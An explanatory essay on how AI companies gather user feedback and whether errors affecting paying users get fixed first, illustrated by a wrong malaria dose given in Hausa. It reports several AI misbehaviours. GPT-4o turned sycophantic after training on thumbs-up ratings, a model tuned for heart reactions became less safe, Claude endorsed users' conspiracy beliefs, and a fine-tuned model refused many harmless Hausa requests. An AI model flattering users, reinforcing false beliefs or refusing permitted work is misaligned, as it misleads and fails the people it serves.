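# Whose errors get fixed when AI feedback comes mostly from paying users

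## How feedback corrects a model, and where money can enter

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer what people type to it. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Google, which runs Gemini, sell access to these models and keep changing them after release, partly because people keep running into mistakes. Companies rely on feedback data to find those mistakes. Feedback data is any record of how people judge or react to a model's answers that the company uses to evaluate or train the model. It comes from users, hired workers, and members of the public who vote between rival answers.

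Fixing a model's errors takes staff time and computing power, and no company can fix them all. Because paying customers bring in the revenue, companies may first fix the errors those customers encounter, while people who cannot pay, or who write in a language few customers use, wait longer. Whether this happens depends on several steps between a mistake and its correction, and money does not have the same effect at each step.

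### A wrong dose in Hausa

Suppose a mother in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot in Hausa how much malaria medicine to give her small son. It answers in good Hausa but gives double the right dose. For the next parent to get a better answer, someone has to notice the error, and evidence of it has to reach the company, which has to be free to use it. Then someone has to choose to fix this error, engineers have to correct it, and someone has to check that the fix worked.

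The case is invented but plausible. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run on ordinary hardware without an internet connection averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A much more capable model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, dropped only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

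The questions covered treatment advice and the handling of emergencies, but not doses. The study is small, with 128 answers and no clinicians among the raters, who also disagreed about what counts as harm. They initially flagged 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful. The team then settled the disagreements using a rule it wrote after seeing them, which lowered the figure to 25%. The gap between the small models and the large one is a more reliable finding, because both raters found it independently. Money can therefore matter before anyone gives feedback, because a strong model requires a connection, and perhaps a subscription, that the mother may not have.

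### Where the answer came from

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns language and facts from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The developer then trains the model to behave as intended. This stage, called post-training, takes a great deal of human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the amount.

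One method of post-training is to train the model to imitate good answers. Another is to let the model write its own answers, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often do the scoring by testing whether the result is correct. For most other tasks, the scores depend on human judgment. Developers hire annotators to write, compare or grade answers. Because annotators cannot read everything a model produces in training, developers use their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which of two answers annotators would prefer and does the scoring in their place. If no annotator ever compared two Hausa answers about medicine, the reward model extrapolates its score for such an answer from other material.

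A company usually combines several kinds of score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each score shapes the model. A company can therefore favour some users without anyone deciding to, by giving more weight to a score that reflects them better than others.

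### From noticing to checking again

Users can easily spot a garbled reply. In the Hausa tests, one model returned nothing for most prompts and another answered many in Swahili, which a Hausa speaker would notice at once. But a wrong number in fluent Hausa looks just like a right one, and Gabriel and colleagues point out that the people most likely to ask lack the clinical knowledge to catch it. Money helps people catch these errors, because a family that can afford a doctor may hear the right dose in time, and a hospital that has bought access to a model has clinicians reading its answers.

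When a user notices an error, the company can learn from it only if it receives some sign of it. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-down, a written complaint or a vote between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from behaviour, as when someone rephrases a question, rejects suggested code or leaves the service. Asking users for feedback interrupts them, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of real chat logs for passing reactions. Training on the content of those reactions, and not just on whether they were positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones, so even when users do react, their reactions may be hard to learn from.

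Paying customers can also give feedback when they cancel. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, some Indian subscribers who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, were asked why in a survey. Those who said it was the price and named Gemini as their alternative reportedly got a discount. The mother in Kano has a free account, so if she gives up on the chatbot, she just stops opening it and has no subscription to cancel.

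At the next step, paying can keep a customer's corrections from improving the model. The major providers exclude business customers' conversations from training by default but train on those of many free users. If a clinician at a paying hospital caught the wrong dose, the correction might not get past the hospital. If the mother's answer came from a small model running offline on a laptop, her reaction doesn't reach the developer.

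If the signal does get through, it is one of a great many, and someone has to decide that it matters. The danger to a child is a reason to fix the error, but a company also has a financial reason to fix whatever is irritating subscribers or large customers. The number of reports matters too, because companies watch averages. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. One bad answer in Hausa would hardly change any of those figures, whether or not the user paid.

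OpenAI's account of one repair shows how quickly a company can fix a fault once it notices it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreement. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in its trial liked the new version. After watching early use and feedback for two days, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

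That account doesn't depend on who was paying. But the quick fix worked only because an earlier version without the fault existed. For the Hausa dose, there may never have been a good version to go back to, in which case somebody would have to produce one.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work. The team wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, which is a different problem from getting doses right but uses similar materials. They ran 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset through Google Translate. People then corrected 3,000 of them in four passes, for grammar, meaning, level of formality and local detail. The pass for meaning mattered because machine translation had softened the harmful language that the examples were supposed to contain. The team trained Qwen2.5‑7B‑Instruct,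 a small open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used modest hardware, just two data-centre chips. People who could write good Hausa and would spend the time were scarcer, and a company has to pay them or find volunteers.

Their repair also had side effects, and no version of the model was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The model trained to imitate the 3,000 corrected examples refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations cut that to 24.5% and improved the Hausa. A further round of training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered needless refusals to 11%, but the graders then rated about 95% of the refusals of harmful requests as poor Hausa.

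The last step is checking, which is easy to skip. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company said afterwards that it was adding one. Someone has to build such a test and run it on every later version, because any update can undo an old fix. GPT‑4o alone had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT. The graders need testing too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives instructions for inserting exactly one wrong dose or schedule into an answer to a health question, to see whether graders catch it. Ideally, a grader of medical answers in Hausa would know both the language and the medicine. Gabriel and colleagues used two fluent speakers without clinical qualifications, while Lemofouet and colleagues used Gemini.

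### Unsafe, or merely unable

The Hausa work also shows the need to distinguish a model's ability from its alignment quality, meaning how reliably it is helpful, honest and safe for a given group of users. Before any Hausa training, Qwen2.5 refused all 500 harmful requests that Lemofouet and colleagues gave it. But 96.2% of the refusals were poor Hausa, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. It produced nothing harmful because it could produce very little in Hausa. A company that looked only at the refusal rate would conclude that it had nothing to fix.

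The wrong dose could be a failure of ability or of honesty. Perhaps the model never learned the right number, or learned it in English and cannot give it in Hausa, which would be a failure of ability. Or perhaps it had a shaky grasp of the question and still stated a figure with full confidence, which would be a failure of honesty. A thumbs-down looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Training on people's preferences can teach a model to admit doubt or to send a parent to a clinic, but it is a poor way to teach a language, as the setback in fluency suggests. Spending more on feedback will not help much where the model mainly lacks Hausa.

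### Three meanings of purchasing power

Users' purchasing power can mean their income per head, the size of their market or what they actually pay. A group of users can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, so whether quality follows purchasing power can depend on which one is meant.

Maltese speakers are fairly rich. The IMF (2026) projected Malta's economic output per head at $49,277 for 2025, more than seventeen times India's figure of about $2,800 (Federal Reserve, *India and the Global Economy, Accessible Data*, 2026).

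Ranking the languages by market size reverses the order. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) estimate a language's economic weight by multiplying the output of each country where it is official by the share of people who speak it, then adding up the results. Maltese is among the three smallest of their 30 languages. Malta has some 563,000 people, and even if all of them spoke Maltese, the total would be about $28 billion. The study leaves out Hindi, but the same method gives a rough figure. The data aggregator Knoema puts India's output at about $3.6 trillion in 2023 and, using the 2001 census, gives Hindi as the main language of 41% of the population. That makes nearly $1.5 trillion, some fifty times the Maltese total. The census is old and Hindi speakers may earn less than the average Indian, but correcting for such things would not close the gap.

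What people pay is a separate matter, since a well-off user in Malta and a poor one in India could both have a paid plan free for a time. In May 2026, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced that citizens who complete a course on AI would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI, 2026). In India, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from November 2025, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people. That plan renews at ₹399 a month, or less than $5, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

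Users who pay nothing can still bring in revenue. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced advertisements for Indian users of those plans in August 2026. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI's head there told The Economic Times that turning use into subscriptions was a challenge, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). A company that prioritized languages by income per head would put Maltese first, while one that went by market size would favor Hindi. If it went by this year's subscription revenue, its priorities could change whenever a free offer ended.

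### Rival explanations for unequal quality

Models serve some groups worse than others, and money is only one possible reason. Companies may put more effort where they earn revenue or expect to. Models may also learn a language less well when little text is available in it, whatever its speakers earn. The number of users may matter separately from revenue, because errors are more likely to be noticed where many people use the product. Bengio and colleagues put adoption above 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Finally, some errors may be fixed less often because they are harder to check. A program can test a piece of code in moments, while checking a drug dose given in Hausa takes someone who knows both the language and medicine.

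These explanations are hard to separate. Richer economies also produce more web text, as Hakimov and colleagues note, and people with money and good internet connections tend to be heavier users. Hausa does badly on all four counts, so we cannot tell from a wrong dose in Hausa which explanation is responsible. Comparing Maltese, which has a small, rich group of speakers, with Hindi, which has a large, poor one, is more useful because how each group fares should depend on which explanation is right.

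## Who pays, and whose conversations may be used for training

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that the service had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That is roughly one subscriber for every twelve weekly users.

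The share of weekly users who pay is rising, but comparing OpenAI's February and December totals directly overstates the increase. In February OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, but that subscriber count covered only individual plans, while the December total includes business plans. ChatGPT also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item. Adding them gives about 59 million payers, or one in fifteen weekly users, so the number of payers grew by about 70% in nine months rather than doubling. OpenAI has not said how the December total divides between individuals and businesses. Some subscribers may also go a week without opening ChatGPT, in which case slightly fewer than one in twelve weekly users pay.

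Use has far outpaced payment in India. In June, *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) described the country as OpenAI's second-largest market. By November it ranked first by weekly users, and Prabhjeet Singh, the managing director OpenAI had hired, said the number of users in India had doubled since January. OpenAI had counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February, but EconoTimes cautions that the current total cannot be calculated from that figure because Singh gave no number for January. He also did not say how many Indians pay. Some have the free year of ChatGPT Go, and IBTimes India reported in August that OpenAI is also turning to advertising, aimed at both free users and Go subscribers.

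People who don't yet pay can still attract a company's attention. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports Singh as saying that most of India does not use English as its main language, so OpenAI's real focus there is Hindi and the regional languages. Singh also mentioned voice features and products for cheap Android phones. These remarks describe intentions and aren't evidence of how well ChatGPT answers in Hindi, but they do suggest that OpenAI is thinking about potential users as well as current revenue.

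### What the terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have one set of training rules for individuals, whether or not they pay, and another for businesses. For developers who use Gemini models through the API, the interface through which software calls a model, Google's training rules depend on whether they pay.

| Service | May the company train on conversations by default? | What changes this |
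|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free and paid individual plans | Yes | The user opts out |
| ChatGPT business plans and the OpenAI API | No | The organisation opts in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | The user changes the setting |
| Claude business plans and API | No | Someone sends feedback, or the organisation opts in |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | Yes | The user turns off Keep Activity |
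| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | The developer adds a billing account |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Google still collects feedback that customers send directly |

OpenAI may train on conversations from both free users and Plus subscribers, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Both groups can opt out altogether or use a Temporary Chat to keep a particular conversation out of training.

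Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2025. Until then, it trained on individuals' conversations only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude and new users choose when they sign up, but the policy now permits training unless the user has the setting off. Users still had this choice after further changes in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

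If a user agrees to let Anthropic train on their conversations, the company keeps them for five years instead of 30 days, so a single exchange could be used to train several generations of models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that even if a user refuses, the company may still use conversations it flags for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses.

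Payment most directly affects whether conversations may be used for training in Google's API. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses prompts and answers from the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. It does not use those from the paid service this way. Suppose a charity in Kano builds a farming adviser in Hausa on the unpaid service. Google can learn from the adviser's conversations, including the mistakes in them. If the adviser becomes popular and the charity adds a billing account to handle the traffic, Google stops learning from the conversations just as more farmers start using it. Paying customers can also benefit from what Google learns from unpaid use, since the products it may improve include the ones it sells to businesses.

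Google applies its paid-service data rules to everyone in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, including developers who pay nothing. Developers anywhere must also use the paid service if they offer an app to people in those places. Malta is in the European Economic Area, so Google cannot use the conversations in a Maltese app built on Gemini to improve its models. It can use those in a Hindi app for Indian users if the developer is on the unpaid service, in which case the richer group of speakers supplies less data than the poorer one.

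In an automated assessment of Google's terms, Terms.Law (2026) advises Gemini app users to turn off the Keep Activity setting if they do not want Google to use their chats to improve Gemini. It also warns that human reviewers see some consumer chats.

### Free users probably supply most of the conversations

Given these rules, paying users are unlikely to supply most of the conversations that OpenAI may train on. ChatGPT has about eleven free users for every paying user, and OpenAI excludes business plans by default. If business plans account for about 15% of paying users, as they did in February, there are about 85 million individual subscribers and 1.1 billion free users. The average individual subscriber would have to produce about thirteen times as much conversation as the average free user for the two groups to contribute equally. Subscribers probably do use ChatGPT more, and a programmer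 who works with it all day may well produce that much, but an average that high seems unlikely. Opt-outs could shift the balance in either direction, depending on who uses them.

The balance is different for products that free users cannot get. In December 2026 OpenAI extended dots, assistants that take on continuing tasks without waiting for a prompt, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Plus, Pro and the business plans, but neither the free plan nor Go. Nearly everyone who encounters a fault in dots is therefore on a paid plan, apart from people with a complimentary subscription, such as the Maltese who complete their government's AI course. Since OpenAI does not train on business accounts by default, the conversations it may train on are mostly those of individuals on Plus and Pro. If companies keep launching such assistants on paid plans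 first, subscribers will find the early errors.

Supplying data also doesn't guarantee that an error gets fixed. OpenAI may train on an individual's conversations, but it can choose which ones, if any, to use. Free users could supply most of the text while engineers spend most of their time on faults that bother subscribers and businesses.

### The largest customers are mostly absent

Businesses account for more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that only 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. But by April 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the corporate card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before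 IPO* (2026).

Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. If MediaPost's figure still holds, all individual subscribers together provide less than 20%, which is less than those five companies do. The five companies' share may be shrinking, since other customers generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter.

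An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, though the story is second-hand. OpenAI would need more than 100 million subscribers at the Indian price of ChatGPT Go to take in as much in a month.

Large customers can also increase their spending quickly, and they can leave. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which implies that existing customers spend nine times what the same customers spent earlier, usually a year before. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A company that can switch to Anthropic's latest model that quickly may find it easy to switch to a competitor's. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential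 and, frankly, escalating".

Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to care about errors that annoy its largest customers, but by default it cannot train on the conversations in which those errors occur. The business rules also cover the prompts and answers of everyone who uses a product that a business has built on the API, including people who have never dealt with Anthropic. If thousands of that product's users rephrase the same question because the answer was wrong, the business may notice, but Anthropic cannot train on those exchanges unless someone passes them on.

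Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A parent in Kano is presumably one of those people. But the duty is too general to settle whether engineers should spend next month on Hausa or on a large customer's code.

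### How business customers can still influence a model

The simplest way round the default is to rate an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to the business-product version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone on a Claude business plan does this, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. So a clinician at a paying hospital who spots a wrong dose in Hausa could send Anthropic the correction this way. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off for everyone, and a hospital might have good reason to, since the conversation could include a patient's details.

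Anthropic also collects ratings without the conversations behind them. Its programming tool, Claude Code, occasionally asks users how a session is going. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that answering records only the rating. Claude Code may then ask for the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic can keep the transcript for up to six months but cannot train models on it. The survey runs by default even when a company gets Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, where written feedback reports are off by default. Anthropic could learn from the ratings that a new version is annoying programmers at large firms, but the transcripts would be more useful for working out why.

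Google collects similar data from its paid API customers. It does not use their prompts and answers to improve its products, but it does collect their direct communications and feedback, measurements of quality and performance, and records of errors and of when its safety filters activate.

Companies can also agree to share more, and providers have sometimes paid them to. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes an offer of free tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write and that OpenAI uses to bill for its API. Eligible organisations that share their traffic get up to a million free tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. The limits are a quarter of that for organisations in the two lowest usage tiers.

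OpenAI offers a capped daily allowance to API customers who share their inputs and outputs, which is worth more to a small developer than to a company with a large bill. OpenAI does not let enterprise customers share this data, and the offer also excludes organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep what they send. So the offer mainly brings in data from smaller API customers.

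Anthropic's equivalent is better suited to heavy users. Through its Development Partner Program, an organisation can let Anthropic train on its Claude Code sessions. In 2025 Anthropic offered members a discount on each million tokens until 31 July, so members who used more saved more. The programme is open only to companies that buy directly from Anthropic and covers only programming, so it gives Anthropic more evidence about code but none about, say, medical advice. Anthropic tells prospective members that their data will help improve Claude's coding "across all users". That is plausible, but a programmer has more to gain from better coding than a parent asking about malaria.

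Large customers are also more likely to have someone at the company they can talk to. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, customers who pay in advance can join the programme through their account settings, while those who pay by invoice must ask their account executive whether they are eligible. An account executive could presumably pass on complaints about recurring faults too, but Anthropic's description covers only eligibility. Some customers who spend less also have direct contact with the company. Members of Anthropic's *Claude Startups* programme can attend group sessions with its Applied AI team every other week, but places are limited, and the latest intake filled up before Anthropic had reviewed every application.

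OpenAI also lets API customers share the evaluations they have written to check a model's answers, and runs up to seven a week for them free. It uses the shared data to measure its models' quality and to inform future testing and training. Zero-retention customers cannot take part. OpenAI bars Enterprise customers from sharing ordinary traffic, but does not list them among those barred from sharing evaluations.

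A good test can be more useful than many conversations, because it can include the right answer, or a rule for recognising it, and OpenAI could run it again on every new version. If a hospital wrote 200 dosing questions with correct answers, OpenAI could use them to find the error and check that it stayed fixed. Writing them takes clinicians' time, which a rich hospital can more easily spare. But the offer does not require heavy spending, so a small charity with an API account could share a test in Hausa if it could find people to write one.

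## Which failures are noticed and which leave no trace

Most people who get a bad answer never object to it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to search 100,000 English conversations for failures. The conversations came from WildChat, whose volunteers got free access to ChatGPT and let researchers publish their chats. The models found something wrong in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of trouble. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

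These figures probably make users look more passive than they are. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no second message in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The models of 2023 and 2024 also made far more mistakes than current ones. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They say most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained.

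### What each kind of signal misses

People seldom press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, though it takes only a second. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Both rates are shares of all replies, good and bad, so neither shows how often people who get a wrong answer report it.

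The answers that people do rate are not representative of all answers. Heart reactions to Meta's AI are concentrated in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as a way of saying goodbye. Users tend not to give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. When Han and colleagues trained a model to earn more hearts, it earned up to 28% more in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training too strongly for hearts could also produce a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

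A written complaint can explain what was wrong, but it takes more effort. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and sought out people who had given feedback. Even in that group, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and only 29% had written a comment. The commenters mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and few wrote mainly to raise a social or ethical concern.

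Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute some of this to the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons. The comment box came with tick boxes about whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and by May 2024 a list of ready-made categories had replaced the blank box. Each person rates an answer alone and cannot change the rating later. If a nurse in Kano saw three children whose parents had got the same wrong dose from ChatGPT, she could not use the buttons to report the pattern, and she could not report anything with them unless she used ChatGPT herself. If one of the parents had pressed thumbs-up before the child fell ill, they could not change that rating afterwards.

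Many users object in the conversation, by repeating the question or telling the model it got something wrong. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message. The model found a reaction in about 8% of all messages, more than thirteen times as many as the feedback buttons collected, and most of the reactions were negative. Human raters agreed with 85% of the negative labels in a sample. But the method needs a second message from the user, which a third of the conversations lacked. It also measures mood rather than correctness, and a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that contains a subtle bug.

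Edits can show which part of an answer was wrong. If a programmer accepts a suggested line of code and rewrites half of it, a company that runs the editor can compare the two versions. But Nam and colleagues point out that counting accepted suggestions suits simple code completion better than chat, where users don't necessarily accept anything. If someone copies a chatbot's letter into an email and corrects it there, the chatbot's developer never sees the edit.

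Leaving is the hardest reaction to interpret. The most common pattern among WildChat's hidden failures was that the user abruptly stopped, but people also stop when they have what they came for. Companies can look for patterns across many users. At Meta, a ten-point rise in the share of thumbs-down on a user's first day was associated with 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. At Google, developers who wrote more negative messages in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, with a correlation of only 0.15. A company can use these correlations to detect that people are unhappy, but not to identify which answers were wrong, and users who leave can't report later errors.

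Some failures even earn praise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes about 50 cases in which users of Claude came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, often after Claude had endorsed them. Most expressed continued belief, and the quoted phrases include "thank you for saving the day Claude". In about 50 other cases, people sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and many came back to say they regretted it. The message often led to a quarrel or a rejection, which alerted these users to the mistake. But a parent who gives a child the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice may never connect the effects with that advice.

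### Who objects

Experienced users are more likely to give feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though neither link was strong. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, about a third did not know the features existed. Among the minority who had trouble using ChatGPT or giving feedback, the most common obstacles were language and internet connection. The respondents were mostly young and European, so the percentages may not hold for ChatGPT users in general.

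In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted about 21,000 WildChat conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the model. In the most skilled group, 64% of conversations contained a failure and 59% of those failures were visible. In the least skilled group, the figures were 24% and 12%. Multiplying each pair gives about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 3 for the least skilled. A company that counted only visible failures would think the most skilled users met failures about thirteen times as often as the least skilled, when the true ratio was less than three. The skilled users met more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks.

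The contrast is partly true by definition, because the AI model that graded users' skill counted pushing back as a sign of skill. Skill is also different from wealth. Everyone in WildChat had free access, so these differences arose without anyone paying. Paying users may still speak up more, since they probably use chatbots more and practice seems to help. Visibility also varies by subject. In their study of invisible failures, Potts and Sudhof found that visible ones were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell at once that something doesn't work.

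### From errors to usable reports

Several things therefore determine how many reports about a group's own language reach the engineers:

usable reports = interactions × share held in the group's own language × error rate × chance of signalling an error × share the company may use

Two hypothetical groups each have a million interactions with a chatbot. Group A always writes in its own language. Group B does so a tenth of the time and otherwise uses English.

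| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share in the group's own language | 100% | 10% |
| Error rate in that language | 2% | 10% |
| Errors in that language | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of signalling an error | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share the company may use | 50% | 50% |
| Usable reports | 100 | 25 |

The model makes errors five times as often in group B's language as in group A's, but the company receives only a quarter as many reports about them. An engineer who ranked problems by number of reports would start with group A's.

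Group B's use of English lowers its number of reports the most. If its members wrote only in their own language and nothing else changed, they would produce 250 reports, well above group A's total. If they kept using English but became as ready to object as group A, they would produce only 50. The company could correct for part of this by dividing the reports by the number of conversations in each language. That gives one report per 10,000 conversations for group A and one per 4,000 for group B, so failures would look two and a half times as common in group B's language. They are actually five times as common, but its speakers are half as likely to object.

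Payment can also favour group B. If group A were mainly business customers and the company could use only a tenth of their reactions, group A would yield 20 usable reports, fewer than group B. In practice the numbers also affect one another, since a high error rate may lead people to use English.

### Fallen trees in New York

When a group of users sends few reports, a company cannot easily tell whether they meet few errors or rarely report them. Cities have the same trouble with potholes and fallen trees. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. The first report of a damaged tree establishes that there is a problem, and any further reports before an inspector comes show how readily people in that area report such problems.

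If residents report independently and at a steady rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time in which they could have come in. Suppose ten damaged trees in one neighbourhood each wait 30 days for an inspector after the first report, and together draw 15 more reports in that time. That is 15 reports in 300 days of waiting, or one every 20 days per tree. A newly damaged tree there would therefore go unreported for 20 days on average.

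The team applied a fuller version of this method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. People in downtown Manhattan reported problems of comparable type and danger three times as fast as people in Queens. For one kind of hazardous tree, the average delay before the first report was 2.2 days across Manhattan and 4.3 across Queens. The city's response widened the gap, with the most dangerous cases typically taking 2 days from damage to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens.

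Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported tree problems faster. But a neighbourhood one standard deviation richer reported only about 5% faster. Population density mattered more, presumably because more people walk past each tree. Some of the other associations were different in Chicago. A simple count of problems would have been misleading, because the neighbourhoods that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded problems per tree.

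Liu and colleagues suggest using the method for software bugs, which several people can run into separately. It would be harder to use for a chatbot's wrong answers, because usually only one person sees a given answer and the next person to ask gets different wording. The company would first have to recognise the same error in many separate conversations. It would be easier to copy the remedy that New York's parks department was considering, which was to inspect more often in neighbourhoods where residents report little. An AI company could test its models most carefully in the languages in which it gets the least feedback.

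### Switching to English hides the failure

Something like the 10% in the invented example happens in real use. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between April and September 2024. To compare countries, they sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories. They kept only people with at least five conversations.

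In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the share of the population that knows English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, users were disproportionately likely to write in English. Daepp and Slaughter then compared how much people used each language with the average score of 15 models in that language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test. People generally used languages that scored below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that, use rose with the score. The languages of Europe and the Americas averaged 64.6, those of Asia and Oceania 58.1 and the five African languages 41.3. African languages were almost entirely missing from the conversations.

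When a student in Kano asks a question in Hausa, gets nonsense and asks again in English, the company has a record of one failure and one success. The next day she starts in English, so the company records no failure. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up, she improves the chatbot's figures for Nigeria. The lack of Hausa conversations may also look like a lack of demand for Hausa, which weakens the business case for improving it. Someone who knows no English has to put up with the Hausa answers or leave, and anyone who left after fewer than five conversations is missing from Daepp and Slaughter's data.

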